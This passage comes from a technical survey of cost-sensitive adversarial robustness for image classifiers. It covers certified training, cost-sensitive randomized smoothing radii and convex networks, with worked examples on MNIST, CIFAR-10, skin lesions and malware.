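$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i -\log p(y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_y \frac{1}{N_y} \sum_{i:\,y_i = y} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k} C(y \to k)\, e^{-J_i(y \to k)}\Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the $N$ unaltered images. The second penalises low bounds, with the penalty averaged over the $N_y$ images of each class. Errors with zero cost drop out of the sum, so training does not penalise the network for remaining vulnerable to them.

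Suppose only one wrong class matters for an image, and the bound $J$ is 1. At a cost of 1, the penalty is $\log(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.31. At a cost of 10, it is about 1.54, and $J$ has to rise to 3.3 to bring it back to 0.31. Multiplying the cost by 10 has the same effect as subtracting $\ln 10$, about 2.3, from $J$. The minimum-cost rule shifts the border by the same distance but takes all of it from the other class, whereas training can also gain some of that distance by changing the weights.

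Raising the weight α increases the number of certified images but also the number of mistakes on unaltered ones. When α is zero, training does not account for attacks. Zhang and Evans tried a range of values for each task and compared the resulting networks on validation images. They discarded every network that misclassified more than 4% of handwritten digits, or 35% of CIFAR-10 images, and kept the one with the fewest missing certificates. Without such a limit on errors, a network could protect every 4 from being read as a 9 by never predicting 9.

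### Results on digits and photographs

The digits came from MNIST, and the ℓ∞ budget was 0.2, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. As a baseline, Zhang and Evans trained a network of the same design with Wong and Kolter's uniform loss. It misclassified 3.39% of unaltered test images, and 13.80% of the images lacked a certificate against at least one error. Certificates were missing more often between digits that look alike. About 10% of the 9s had no certificate against being read as a 4, while 0.26% of the 1s had none against being read as a 9.

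They then trained a new network for each task, counting only certain errors, all at the same cost. The uncertified error is the share of the relevant images without a certificate against every error that counts:

| Errors that count (MNIST) | Class pairs | Uniform training | Cost-sensitive training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 1 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 90% |
| Any digit read as 8 | 9 | 5.24% | 0.54% | 90% |
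| 8 read as any other digit | 9 | 22.28% | 5.75% | 74% |
| Ten random pairs | 10 | 5.01% | 2.18% | 56% |
| The ten most vulnerable pairs | 10 | 11.14% | 7.02% | 37% |
| Odd digit read as any other digit | 45 | 14.45% | 9.97% | 31% |

The networks in the table misclassified between 3.00% and 3.52% of unaltered images, so the protection cost almost no accuracy.

The gain shrinks as more errors matter, because ignoring the rest frees up less of the model's capacity. A developer who cares about one of the 90 pairs can ignore the other 89, but one who cares about every error on odd digits can ignore only half. If all 90 errors cost 1, no pair gets priority and the penalty becomes Wong and Kolter's uniform loss, apart from the averaging by class.

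The number of pairs is only part of the explanation. Protecting one digit against nine errors worked much better than protecting ten pairs spread over several digits. Training can protect a single class by pushing all its borders outwards into the neighbouring classes. When errors in both directions count, such as 4 read as 9 and 9 read as 4, moving the border helps one class and harms the other. The network then has to separate the two classes better, which is hardest for digits that look alike.

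On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans used a budget of 2/255:

| Errors that count (CIFAR-10) | Class pairs | Uniform training | Cost-sensitive training | Errors on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog labelled bird | 1 | 19.90% | 1.20% | 27.88% |
| Cat labelled plane | 1 | 9.30% | 2.60% | 28.63% |
| Any class labelled deer | 9 | 16.99% | 3.77% | 26.69% |
| Dog labelled anything else | 9 | 57.20% | 28.90% | 30.69% |
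| Animal labelled as a vehicle | 24 | 16.67% | 7.42% | 26.65% |
| Vehicle labelled as an animal | 24 | 12.07% | 8.00% | 27.60% |

The uniform network misclassified 31.80% of unaltered images, so cost-sensitive training improved both measures. The costs may not account for all of the improvement, because the uniform loss has no separate term for unaltered images and no α to adjust. A uniform cost matrix with a well-chosen α would have been a fairer baseline.

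Training also raises the bound directly, so part of the improvement may come from a tighter bound rather than from a network that is harder to fool.

Zhang and Evans describe their networks as toy models. Their budget of 2/255 is a quarter of the usual one for CIFAR-10, and even their best network misclassified about a quarter of unaltered photographs. Later training methods based on randomized smoothing do not need the convex bound.

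### Four ways to train the same classifier

The clearest evidence on how robustness and low cost interact is a comparison of four networks on MNIST, again at a budget of 0.2. Zhang and Evans based the costs loosely on a forger who alters the digits on a cheque. Reading a digit as a higher one has a cost equal to the square of the difference, while reading a digit as a lower one has a cost of 0.1. Mistaking a 1 for a 9 therefore has a cost of 64.

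The everyday cost is the average cost of the errors on unaltered images. For the robust cost, Zhang and Evans added up the costs of all the errors against which an image has no certificate, and then averaged over the images. All four networks used the most-probable-class rule:

| Training | Errors on unaltered images | Everyday cost | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 0.054 | 85.197 |
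| Ordinary, cost-sensitive | 2.57% | 0.016 | 85.197 |
| Robust, uniform | 3.49% | 0.252 | 1.982 |
| Robust, cost-sensitive | 3.38% | 0.060 | 0.915 |

Ordinary cost-sensitive training nearly tripled the number of errors, but the average cost of an error fell from about 5.9 to 0.6 because the network made far fewer high-cost errors. It did not reduce the robust cost. Uniform robust training cut the robust cost from 85.197 to 1.982 but raised the cost on unperturbed inputs almost fivefold, from 0.054 to 0.252.

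Training for both robustness and error costs gave the lowest robust cost, 0.915, and an everyday cost of 0.060, close to that of the ordinary network. Including the costs in robust training removed most of the conflict seen with uniform training, but the everyday cost was still nearly four times the 0.016 that a network can reach without robust training.

The cost on unaltered images fell along with the robust cost because the images within the attacker's budget include the unaltered one, so a bound that holds for all of them also holds for it. When training raises the bound for a costly confusion, that confusion also becomes rarer on unaltered images.

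A robust cost of 85.197 is the highest possible with this cost matrix and these test images, so neither of the ordinary networks had a certificate against any error. This measure therefore couldn't show whether the cost-sensitive one was harder to attack. The figure also overstates the damage an attack could do, because it counts up to nine errors per image and an attacker can cause only one. Even if every image were given its highest-cost error, the average cost would be about 29.

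That is still enough to make robust training worthwhile when attacks are rare. If attackers always caused the highest-cost misreading in the network with an everyday cost of 0.016, the network trained for both would have a lower overall cost when attackers altered more than about one image in 640.

Like the experiment, this calculation assumes that the same cost matrix applies with and without an attacker. Zhang and Evans doubt that this would hold in practice. For example, labelling a harmless program as malicious has a cost in ordinary use, but an attacker may gain nothing from causing that error.

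The comparison also does not include the minimum-cost rule applied to the output of the uniformly robust network. That rule might have produced part of the drop from 0.252 to 0.060.

### Costs in training without certificates

Training cost-sensitive classifiers for the worst case predates this work. *Adversarial Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Asif, Xing and colleagues, 2015) frames it as a minimax problem, in which the classifier minimises cost under the least favourable version of whatever the training data leave uncertain. Earlier methods minimised a smoother substitute for the cost of errors, because minimising that cost directly is usually intractable. The minimax version keeps the actual costs and is still a convex problem, which computers can solve reliably.

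A small game shows how error costs affect the classifier's strategy. Suppose an opponent can freely choose whether a tumour is benign or malignant, and that a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 10. The classifier's best strategy is to predict "malignant" with probability 10/11, which makes the expected cost about 0.91 whatever the opponent chooses. In the full method, the training data restrict the opponent's choices.

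"Adversarial" means something different here, because the opponent represents uncertainty about the data and doesn't alter images. The method is also one of the earlier ones for simple classifiers.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes*, added costs to the adversarial training of neural networks. They choose one class to protect. Any error into or out of that class costs $c$, which they set to 10, and any other error costs 1. For each image attacked with PGD, the network minimises

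$$L(x+\delta, y) + \sum_k p(k \mid x+\delta)\, C(y \to k)$$

The training loss is the usual cross-entropy plus the expected cost under the network's own probabilities. If the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct class for an attacked image of the protected class, the expected cost is 0.4 × 10, or 4. For an image of another class with the same probability, it is 0.4 × 1, or 0.4, provided that none of the remaining probability is on the protected class.

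This matrix assigns the same cost to every error involving the protected class, regardless of the error's direction. With only two classes, benign and malignant, every error involves the protected class, so a miss and a false alarm both cost 10. To give them different costs, a hospital would need to put a different matrix into the same formula.

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 2.7% to 21.5% when cats were the protected class and from 24.2% to 61.2% when ships were. These gains are relative to a network without adversarial training, so they don't show how much the error costs contributed. Shen and colleagues state that the weighted version protected its class better than uniform adversarial training did, but their results tables don't include a network trained uniformly.

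Other tests were less encouraging. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, another standard method, every network had 0% accuracy on every CIFAR-10 class. Shen and colleagues suspect that their training had distorted the gradients that PGD follows, which would make the networks look more robust than they were. The attack may also have exceeded the budget, because its usual version searches for the smallest successful change without a fixed limit. On CIFAR-100, with a deeper network, they found no clear gain for the three protected classes they report, where accuracy under PGD was at most 2.4%.

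### When there are no errors left to weight

Cost-weighted training can also fail when there is no attacker. Large networks often learn to classify all their training images correctly, and weighting errors by their costs then has no effect because there are no training errors to weight.

*Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* reports that, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, penalising a specific confusion between two classes during training did not make it rarer on test images. For each of the 90 pairs of classes, a trained network was trained further with a loss that penalised only that confusion.

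Their remedy is to create difficult training images. For an image of class $y$ and a costly wrong class $k$, the method searches for the change $\delta_k$ within a budget that makes $k$ most probable. It then trains on the altered image with the correct label:

$$L(x, y) + \lambda \sum_k \tilde{C}(y \to k)\, L(x + \delta_k, y)$$

Here λ sets the weight of the altered images, and $\tilde{C}$ is the cost matrix with each cost raised to a power and the results rescaled to sum to 1. With a power of 3, an error that costs ten times as much gets a thousand times the weight.

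The search stops once the network labels the image as $k$, and it rejects any step that would lead to a third class. The altered images therefore lie close to the border between $y$ and $k$, and training on them pushes that border away from $y$. To save computation, the practical version picks one pair of classes for each batch of images, and it picks pairs with higher error costs more often.

On CIFAR-10 with randomly drawn costs, the method reduced the average cost by 23%, while accuracy fell from 95.70% to 95.54%. Two other cost-sensitive training methods reduced the average cost by 7% to 8%.

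The researchers also tested it on 13,955 photographs of pills from 20 products. A pharmacist assigned costs of 8 or 10 to four dangerous confusions, and every other error cost 1. The total cost on the test images fell from 36 to 18. That result depends on very few images, since the original network made three dangerous errors and the retrained network made one. The pharmacist had also picked the dangerous pairs by reviewing the original network's mistakes, which biases the comparison against that network.

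The method uses attacks only to produce training images and assumes that nobody attacks the finished classifier, so its results don't measure robustness. However, its diagnosis helps explain why costs had so much effect in Zhang and Evans's experiments. A robust loss penalizes every image without a certificate, and more than a tenth of the digits lacked one even after uniform training, so the costs could still influence training through many images.

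More recent evidence on ordinary training also suggests that any gains will be modest. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* compares standard training with several cost-aware methods, including weighting the loss, resampling the data and concentrating on difficult examples. On real datasets, none of these methods consistently beat standard training, though each won in some cases. Using the costs clearly helped only on a synthetic dataset. Letting the network adapt its internal features reduced costs much more than any cost-aware method that kept those features fixed.

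### Reweighting classes by their errors under attack

Adversarial training protects some classes far better than others, and much of the current work on this disparity aims to reduce it rather than to account for error costs. According to *GF-Score* (2026), researchers documented gaps of more than 30 percentage points in robust accuracy between classes in 2021 and have since proposed many methods to narrow them.

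Most of these methods measure how well the model classifies each class under attack during training and emphasize the weak classes more. *FERD* (2025) attacks images with 20 steps of PGD and records the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. It then generates more artificial training images for classes with lower average margins.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjust the labels instead, in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*. Robust training can use soft labels, which give the correct class a target probability below 1. In a first experiment on CIFAR-10, they compared a target of 0.8 for all classes with targets of 0.95 for hard classes and 0.65 for easy ones. Robust accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while average robust accuracy barely changed (52.12% and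 52.36%). Their full method automatically sets the sharpness of each class's labels based on that class's current error.

Neither approach accounts for which wrong class an image is assigned to. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) does so for datasets in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Every ten rounds of training, the method attacks a sample of the training images and counts how often each class is mistaken for each other class. Classes with low robust accuracy get a higher weight. The loss also includes a margin penalty for pairs of classes chosen because the confusion is frequent, the wrong class is common in the data and the network represents the two classes similarly.

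The tests used a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 50 times as many training images as the smallest. For the eight smallest classes, robust accuracy under PGD was 27.06% with the full method and 22.31% without the error-based weights and margins. Removing the margin penalty raised robust accuracy over all ten classes slightly, from 34.92% to 35.41%, but lowered it for the eight smallest classes to 24.61%. In a larger network, robust accuracy on these eight classes under AutoAttack was 25.09% with the method and 15.48% with uniform adversarial training.

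Equalising classes is a different goal from minimising cost. Let $M(y \to k)$ be the share of attacked images of class $y$ that the classifier labels as $k$, and $\pi_y$ the share of all images that belong to class $y$. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) expresses the error of the worst class through this table of confusions. In the same notation, the two goals are to minimise

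$$\max_y \sum_{k \ne y} M(y \to k) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_y \pi_y \sum_{k \ne y} M(y \to k)\, C(y \to k)$$

The worst-class error contains neither the costs nor the class frequencies. Suppose one tumour classifier under attack misses 25% of malignant tumours and raises a false alarm for 25% of benign ones. A second misses 5% and raises a false alarm for 60%. With costs of 10 and 1, the totals for 1,000 images are:

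| Share of malignant tumours | 25% misses, 25% false alarms | 5% misses, 60% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,375 | 550 |
| 1% | 272.5 | 599 |

A method that equalises classes prefers the first classifier in both cases. The cheaper choice depends on how common malignant tumours are.

Equalising protection across classes can also direct effort to the wrong classes. In the ImageNet experiment by Hartnett and colleagues, which changed only the decision rule, 900 of the 1,000 classes were insensitive. A method that equalised protection there would often strengthen classes where errors matter little, such as confusing one dog breed with another.

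Equal protection is reasonable when the costs are similar and the attacker can choose which class to attack. Zhao, Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit a weak class even if the network is robust on average. When the costs differ, an attacker who wants to do damage will target the class with the highest error rate multiplied by cost. If a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, misses would have to be ten times rarer than false alarms to make both classes equally unattractive.

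## Can a classifier be guaranteed against the costly errors alone?

The certificates of Zhang and Evans can exclude harmless errors, but they were practical only for small networks. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, works with networks of any size because it uses only their predictions. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to unequal error costs.

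### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier around an existing network. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy and runs the network on all of them. It then picks the class that the network predicts most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

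A small change to an image may flip the network's answer for that image, but it hardly moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote shares stay similar. If a class has a vote share of $p$, a change with an ℓ2 length of $r$ can at worst move that share to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{or}\quad \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

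Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The limits correspond to the worst-case network, whose border for the class is a flat surface perpendicular to the attacker's change. No other network with the same vote share loses or gains votes faster.

The top class keeps its lead as long as its lower limit is above the upper limit of every other class. If the top class has a share of $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the two limits meet at a distance of

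$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

No change shorter than the certified radius can alter the decision. Adding more noise to the copies gives a larger radius for the same vote shares, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, which brings the shares closer together. Networks trained only on clean images usually do badly on noisy copies, so developers add the noise during training too.

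### Counting only the costly classes

The standard radius covers every possible change of decision. Xin and colleagues count only the changes that cost something. For an image of class $y$, let $\Omega_y$ be the set of wrong classes $k$ with $C(y \to k) > 0$. The cost-sensitive radius replaces the runner-up with the strongest class in that set:

$$r_{\text{cs}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\max_{k \in \Omega_y} p_k\right)\right]$$

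Suppose σ is 0.5 and the votes for an image split as follows, with the remaining 3% spread over other harmless classes:

| Class | Vote share | Worst case after a change of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 0.60 | falls to 0.23 |
| Harmless runner-up | 0.35 | rises to 0.73 |
| Costly class | 0.02 | rises to 0.15 |

The standard radius is 0.25 × (0.253 + 0.385), or about 0.16. The cost-sensitive radius is 0.25 × (0.253 + 2.054), or about 0.58. An attack of length 0.5 might therefore switch the decision to the harmless runner-up, but not to the costly class.

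The cost-sensitive radius is never smaller than the standard one, and the two are equal if every wrong class is costly. A tumour classifier with only two classes has only one possible wrong answer for each input, so the new definition doesn't help it. It can only be improved through training or a different decision threshold.

The radius also doesn't depend on how large a cost is, since a cost of 1 puts a class in $\Omega_y$ just as a cost of 1,000 does. To account for the size of each cost, Xin and colleagues compute a separate radius $r_j$ for each costly class $j$. They calculate the robust cost by summing $C(y \to j)$ over the costly classes whose $r_j$ is no larger than the budget, then averaging over the images for which some error is costly. They set the radius of a wrongly classified image to zero, even if the wrong class is harmless.

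### Estimating the votes

Nobody can run a network on infinitely many noisy copies, so the true vote shares are unknown. The certification algorithm estimates them from a sample and allows for bad luck with a small error probability α:

1. Classify a first batch of noisy copies and note the top class.
2. Classify a larger, fresh batch and count the votes for every class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the top class's share that holds with probability 1 − α. Assume that a single rival has all the other votes, which gives the standard estimate $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.
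4. Compute a more cautious lower bound on the top class's share, at 1 − α/2. For each costly class, compute an upper bound at 1 − α/(2|Ω_y|), where |Ω_y| is the number of costly classes. Put the lower bound and the highest upper bound into the formula for $r_{\text{cs}}$.
5. Return the larger of the two radii, or abstain if neither is positive.

If α is divided among the costly classes, the chance that any bound fails stays below α. In the example above, suppose 2,000 noisy copies give exactly the listed shares, only one class is costly and α is 0.001. The bounds are about 0.563 for the top class and 0.033 for the costly one, so the cost-sensitive estimate is about 0.50. The standard estimate is about 0.08, because it treats all votes outside the top class as belonging to a single class.

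The standard estimate can still be larger than the cost-sensitive one when a costly class holds most of the remaining votes. Using a network trained with noise alone, Xin and colleagues found this for 0.9% of images when one class was costly and 22.1% when all nine wrong classes were. Returning the larger estimate slightly weakens the guarantee. Their proof covers only the cost-sensitive estimate, and the same reasoning applied to the larger of the two gives a failure probability of at most 1.5α.

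The main drawback is speed. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a three-way trade-off between the number of copies, the risk of certifying an image wrongly and the risk of failing to certify a robust one. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 2,000 copies agree, the lower bound at α = 0.001 is 0.9966, so with σ = 0.5 the standard radius cannot exceed about 1.35.

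*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of the network runs that smoothing needs with a quicker test, calibrated on a separate set of images. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 runs per image. With 51 runs per image, 50 of which were used to choose the label, 56% passed the quicker test.

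The method guarantees that, on average over future images, at most 5% will be approved although an attack has flipped their label. As Zargarbashi and colleagues point out, this guarantee doesn't hold for each class separately. If 1% of a hospital's images are malignant, the method could wrongly approve every one of them after an attack and still meet the guarantee. Someone who cares mainly about misses would need to calibrate the test on malignant images alone.

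### Training for a larger radius

The certification algorithm works on any trained network, but Xin and colleagues also train networks to have larger radii where errors are costly. The radius depends on vote counts, which change in jumps and so provide no gradient for training. They therefore replace each vote with the network's probabilities for all classes, averaged over the noisy copies.

For an image with costly errors, the training loss is then

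$$L(x+\eta,\, y) + \lambda \sum_{j \in \Omega_y} C(y \to j)\, M_\gamma(r_j), \qquad M_\gamma(r) = \begin{cases}\gamma - r & \text{if } 0 \le r \le \gamma\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on a noisy copy of the image, where η is the noise. The second penalises a radius below the target γ, in proportion to the cost of the error. If the target is 0.5 and the radius against an error of cost 10 is 0.2, the penalty is 10 × 0.3, or 3. A negative radius means the costly class has the higher average probability. The second term excludes such images, so only the cross-entropy applies to them.

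Images from harmless classes get a similar penalty with a lower target, 4 instead of 16 in the chosen setting. Training therefore keeps pushing borders away from the sensitive class after it has stopped pushing them away from the others. Giving the penalties more weight certifies more images of the sensitive class but lowers overall accuracy. When Xin and colleagues protected cats in CIFAR-10 and raised the weights from 1 to 6, the share of certified cats rose from 22% to 81%, while overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. They chose a weight of 3, which kept accuracy close to that of uniform training.

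### Results on photographs

The main CIFAR-10 tests used σ = 0.5 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Xin and colleagues compared their margin loss with four uniform training methods, and with versions of three of them that simply give sensitive images more weight. The table shows the share of sensitive images with a certificate against the errors that count:

| Errors that count | Best uniform method | Best reweighted method | Margin loss |
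|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled anything else | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Bird or deer labelled anything else | 30.2% | 43.3% | 46.8% |
| Cat labelled bird, deer or dog | 45.2% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| Cat labelled dog | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |

Overall accuracy was between 65% and 68% for all of these networks. In the first row every wrong class is costly, so the new radius equals the standard one and the whole improvement comes from training. Most of that improvement comes from reweighting, which is much simpler than the margin loss. The margin loss has a clear advantage only when a single confusion is costly.

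The effect of counting fewer errors is clearest in a network trained with noise alone. It had certificates for 22.3% of cats against all nine errors and for 50.4% against being labelled a dog. The second figure is higher because it covers one error instead of nine, not because the network was harder to attack.

Much of the protection of cats came from labelling more dogs as cats. Compared with the best uniform method, the margin loss reduced the error rate on unaltered cats from 40.1% to 11.1%, but it raised the share of dogs labelled as cats from 13.6% to 44.3%, an error to which this test assigned no cost. Some of the gain is therefore a shift between classes that changing the decision threshold can produce without retraining. None of the comparisons includes a uniformly trained network with its threshold changed in this way.

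The certified shares are a safer basis for comparison than the reported robust costs. When labelling a cat as a dog is the only costly error, the robust cost should be proportional to the share of cats without a certificate. Yet the network trained with noise alone left 49.6% of cats uncertified and has a reported cost of 0.18, while the best reweighted network left 19.6% uncertified and has a higher reported cost of 0.31.

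Xin and colleagues also compared their margin loss with Zhang and Evans's older method at a budget of 0.25. When labelling a cat as a dog was the only costly error, the certified shares were almost the same, at 93.5% for the margin loss and 92.4% for the older method, but overall accuracy was 80.9% with the margin loss and 61.2% with the older method. With costs of 1, 1 and 10 for labelling a cat as a bird, deer or dog, the robust cost was 2.39 with the margin loss and 2.78 with the older method, at similar accuracies. The older method's certificates are proofs with no sampling error, and Xin and colleagues concede that convex relaxation may give somewhat tighter guarantees where it is feasible.

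On the full ImageNet dataset, the margin loss raised the certified share of street signs from 70% with the best uniform method to 84%, while overall accuracy fell from about 57% to 53%. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so the gain amounts to about seven street signs. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 also allows much less change per pixel in large images. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, it shifts each value by a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

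### Skin lesions at a cost ratio of 10

The test closest to the tumour example used HAM10k, a collection of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, which Xin and colleagues divided into benign and malignant. A miss cost 10 and a false alarm cost 1. Precision and recall in the table refer to malignant lesions, so a recall of 25% means that the network missed 75% of them:

| Training | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Malignant lesions certified |
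|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best uniform method | 82.7% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| Best reweighted method | 81.8% | 39.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
| Margin loss | 83.2% | 52.0% | 41.3% | 34.4% |

The classifier trained with the margin loss did much better than the alternatives, and about five in six of its correct detections of malignant lesions were certified. But it still missed 58.7% of malignant lesions even when there was no attack.

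For comparison, Xin and colleagues state that a standard classifier had a precision of 3.4% and a recall of 39.3%. These two figures cannot both be right. The accuracy, precision and recall in the table imply that about 17% of the test images were malignant, so a classifier that found 39.3% of them would correctly flag 6.8% of all images. At a precision of 3.4%, it would have to flag twice as many images as the test set contains. The two numbers are probably swapped. A recall of 3.4% at a precision of 39.3% would mean the classifier flagged about 1.5% of the images, which is plausible for a network that labels nearly every image benign.

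The description of the data also contains an error. It lists dermatofibroma twice, once with 1,113 images and once with 115, and counts it as malignant. The larger entry is presumably melanoma, which the list omits. Together with the 514 basal cell carcinomas, it makes up 16% of the collection, close to the share implied by the results.

A program that always answers "benign" would be about 83% accurate on these images, as accurate as any network in the table. If a missed cancer has a cost of 10 and a false alarm a cost of 1, a program that always answers "malignant" would have an average cost of about 0.83, because it would misclassify every benign lesion but never miss a cancer. No attacker could change its answer, since it ignores the image. The margin-loss network, the best of the certified networks, has a higher average cost, which works out at about 1.1 on unaltered images, and its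 reported robust cost is 1.17.

The reason is that the costs affected the training but not the decision rule. The smoothed classifier outputs "malignant" only when more than half of the noisy copies are classified that way, while a cost ratio of 10 calls for a threshold of about 9%.

### Convex networks and one-sided guarantees

In some two-class problems, an attacker wants to cause only one kind of error, such as passing off spam as ordinary mail or malware as harmless software. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) presents a network designed for this case. The network certifies only inputs that it assigns to the sensitive class, without needing noisy copies of them.

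The network computes a score $g$ and classifies an input as "sensitive" when the score is positive. The network is designed so that $g$ is convex, meaning its graph never dips below any of its tangents. The tangent at an input therefore limits how far the score can fall as the input changes. If the score is 8 and the tangent falls by at most 6 per unit of distance, the score stays positive for any change shorter than 8/6, or about 1.33.

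In general, the network first passes the input through a simple feature map $\varphi$, which stretches distances by a factor of at most $K$. The certified radius is

$$r(x) = \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{K\,\|\nabla g(\varphi(x))\|_*}$$

The denominator contains the size of the gradient, measured in the dual of the attacker's norm. For an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes, this is the largest absolute value among the gradient's entries. For an ℓ∞ budget, it is the sum of the entries' absolute values.

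The formula is exact in that it involves no sampling, but the radius is still a lower bound on the distance to the border. For example, the score $g(z) = z^2 - 1$ for a single number $z$ is positive when $z$ is above 1 or below −1. At $z = 3$ the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the certified radius is 8/6, or about 1.33, while the border is 2 away.

The same example shows why the guarantee is one-sided. At $z = 0$ the score is −1, the slope is zero and the decision is "harmless". The tangent there does not limit how fast the score can rise, so it cannot rule out a false alarm.

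To make the score convex, Pfrommer and colleagues allow only non-negative weights between the hidden layers and use ReLU neurons. This restricts what the network can learn, because without a feature map the inputs it classifies as harmless must form a single region with no dents or holes. Such a network could in theory classify all the CIFAR-10 training images of cats and dogs correctly, but its accuracy in practice was 73.4%.

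In the malware test, Pfrommer and colleagues trained the network to recognise one malware family, Allaple.A, from files converted into 512 by 512 images with one pixel per byte. The network's certified ℓ1 radii were about a hundred times larger than those from randomized smoothing. A radius of $r$ means that an attacker could rewrite any $r$ bytes without hiding the file from the classifier. Certifying a file took 0.003 seconds, compared with about 112 seconds for smoothing. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, the radii were only comparable to those of other methods.

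Pfrommer and colleagues call the byte interpretation mainly illustrative. Reordering unrelated instructions leaves a program's behaviour unchanged but can alter far more bytes than any certificate covers. Rusert's attack on tampering detectors is one exception to their premise that attackers never aim for false alarms. *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) studies the same one-sided problem for networks with a different structure and leaves classifiers with more than one output score to future work.

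### Certifying the minimum-cost decision

The convex network can also certify a minimum-cost decision, although Pfrommer and colleagues do not present it that way. They let the user move the threshold by adding a constant τ to the score. They trained the score with cross-entropy, so it estimates the log-odds of the sensitive class, and setting τ to $\ln(c_m/c_f)$ makes the decision follow the minimum-cost rule. A convex function plus a constant is convex, so the certificate still holds with $g + \tau$ in place of $g$.

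For a malignant image with a probability of 90%, a cost ratio of 10 raises the numerator from 2.2 to 4.5 and doubles the certified radius, but it also causes more false alarms. Pfrommer and colleagues chose τ in their comparisons to make the two classes equally accurate and did not use costs.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, built unequal costs into a smoothed vote. Their classifier for malware deletes random bytes from each copy of a file instead of adding noise. It then subtracts a class-specific threshold from each vote share before picking the winner, so "malicious" can win with far fewer than half the votes. The certificate allows for this. If an attacker substitutes $r$ bytes, there is a probability of $p_{\text{del}}^r$ that a random copy has lost all of them and looks the same as before. The vote share can therefore change by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. If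 "malicious" has a share of μ and needs a share of ν to win, the decision is safe for up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1 + \nu - \mu)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

changed bytes. With a deletion probability of 99.5% and a share of 90%, this is 101 bytes at a threshold of one half and 330 bytes at a threshold of 1/11. The same formula covers insertions and deletions, which would shift every later byte and defeat an ordinary norm. On a well-known malware detector, Huang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91% for up to 128 edited bytes.

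A threshold on votes still differs from a threshold on probabilities. If the network gives every noisy copy of a tumour image a 12% probability of malignancy, each copy counts as a vote for "benign". No threshold on the votes will then classify the image as malignant, although the minimum-cost rule would.

One remedy is to apply the minimum-cost rule to each noisy copy and take the most common decision. Smoothing works with any classifier, so the standard certificate covers this procedure for any cost matrix. But the most common decision may not have the lowest expected cost when the probabilities are averaged over all copies. Suppose 60% of the copies get a 5% probability of malignancy and 40% get 90%. The most common decision could be "benign" even though the average probability is 39%, which can be high enough to make "malignant" the lower-cost decision.

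Averaging the probabilities before applying the rule avoids this problem. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) notes that the mathematics of smoothing works for averaged scores as well as for votes. With two classes, a certificate for the minimum-cost decision follows directly. If $\bar p$ is the average probability of malignancy and $t$ the threshold, the decision stays "malignant" within a radius of

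$$r = \sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(\bar p) - \Phi^{-1}(t)\right]$$

For an average probability of 40%, a threshold of 1/11 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.54. A classifier using the most-probable-class rule would miss the same image even without an attack.

For more than two classes, the closest published result comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns which action to take in each situation. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify that the action with the highest average value stays the same when someone alters the program's input. A cost is a negative value, so the theorem carries over to classification. If the cheapest decision has an average expected cost of $c_1$, the next cheapest has $c_2$ and no error costs more than $C_{\max}$, the radius is

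$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{c_2}{C_{\max}}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{c_1}{C_{\max}}\right)\right]$$

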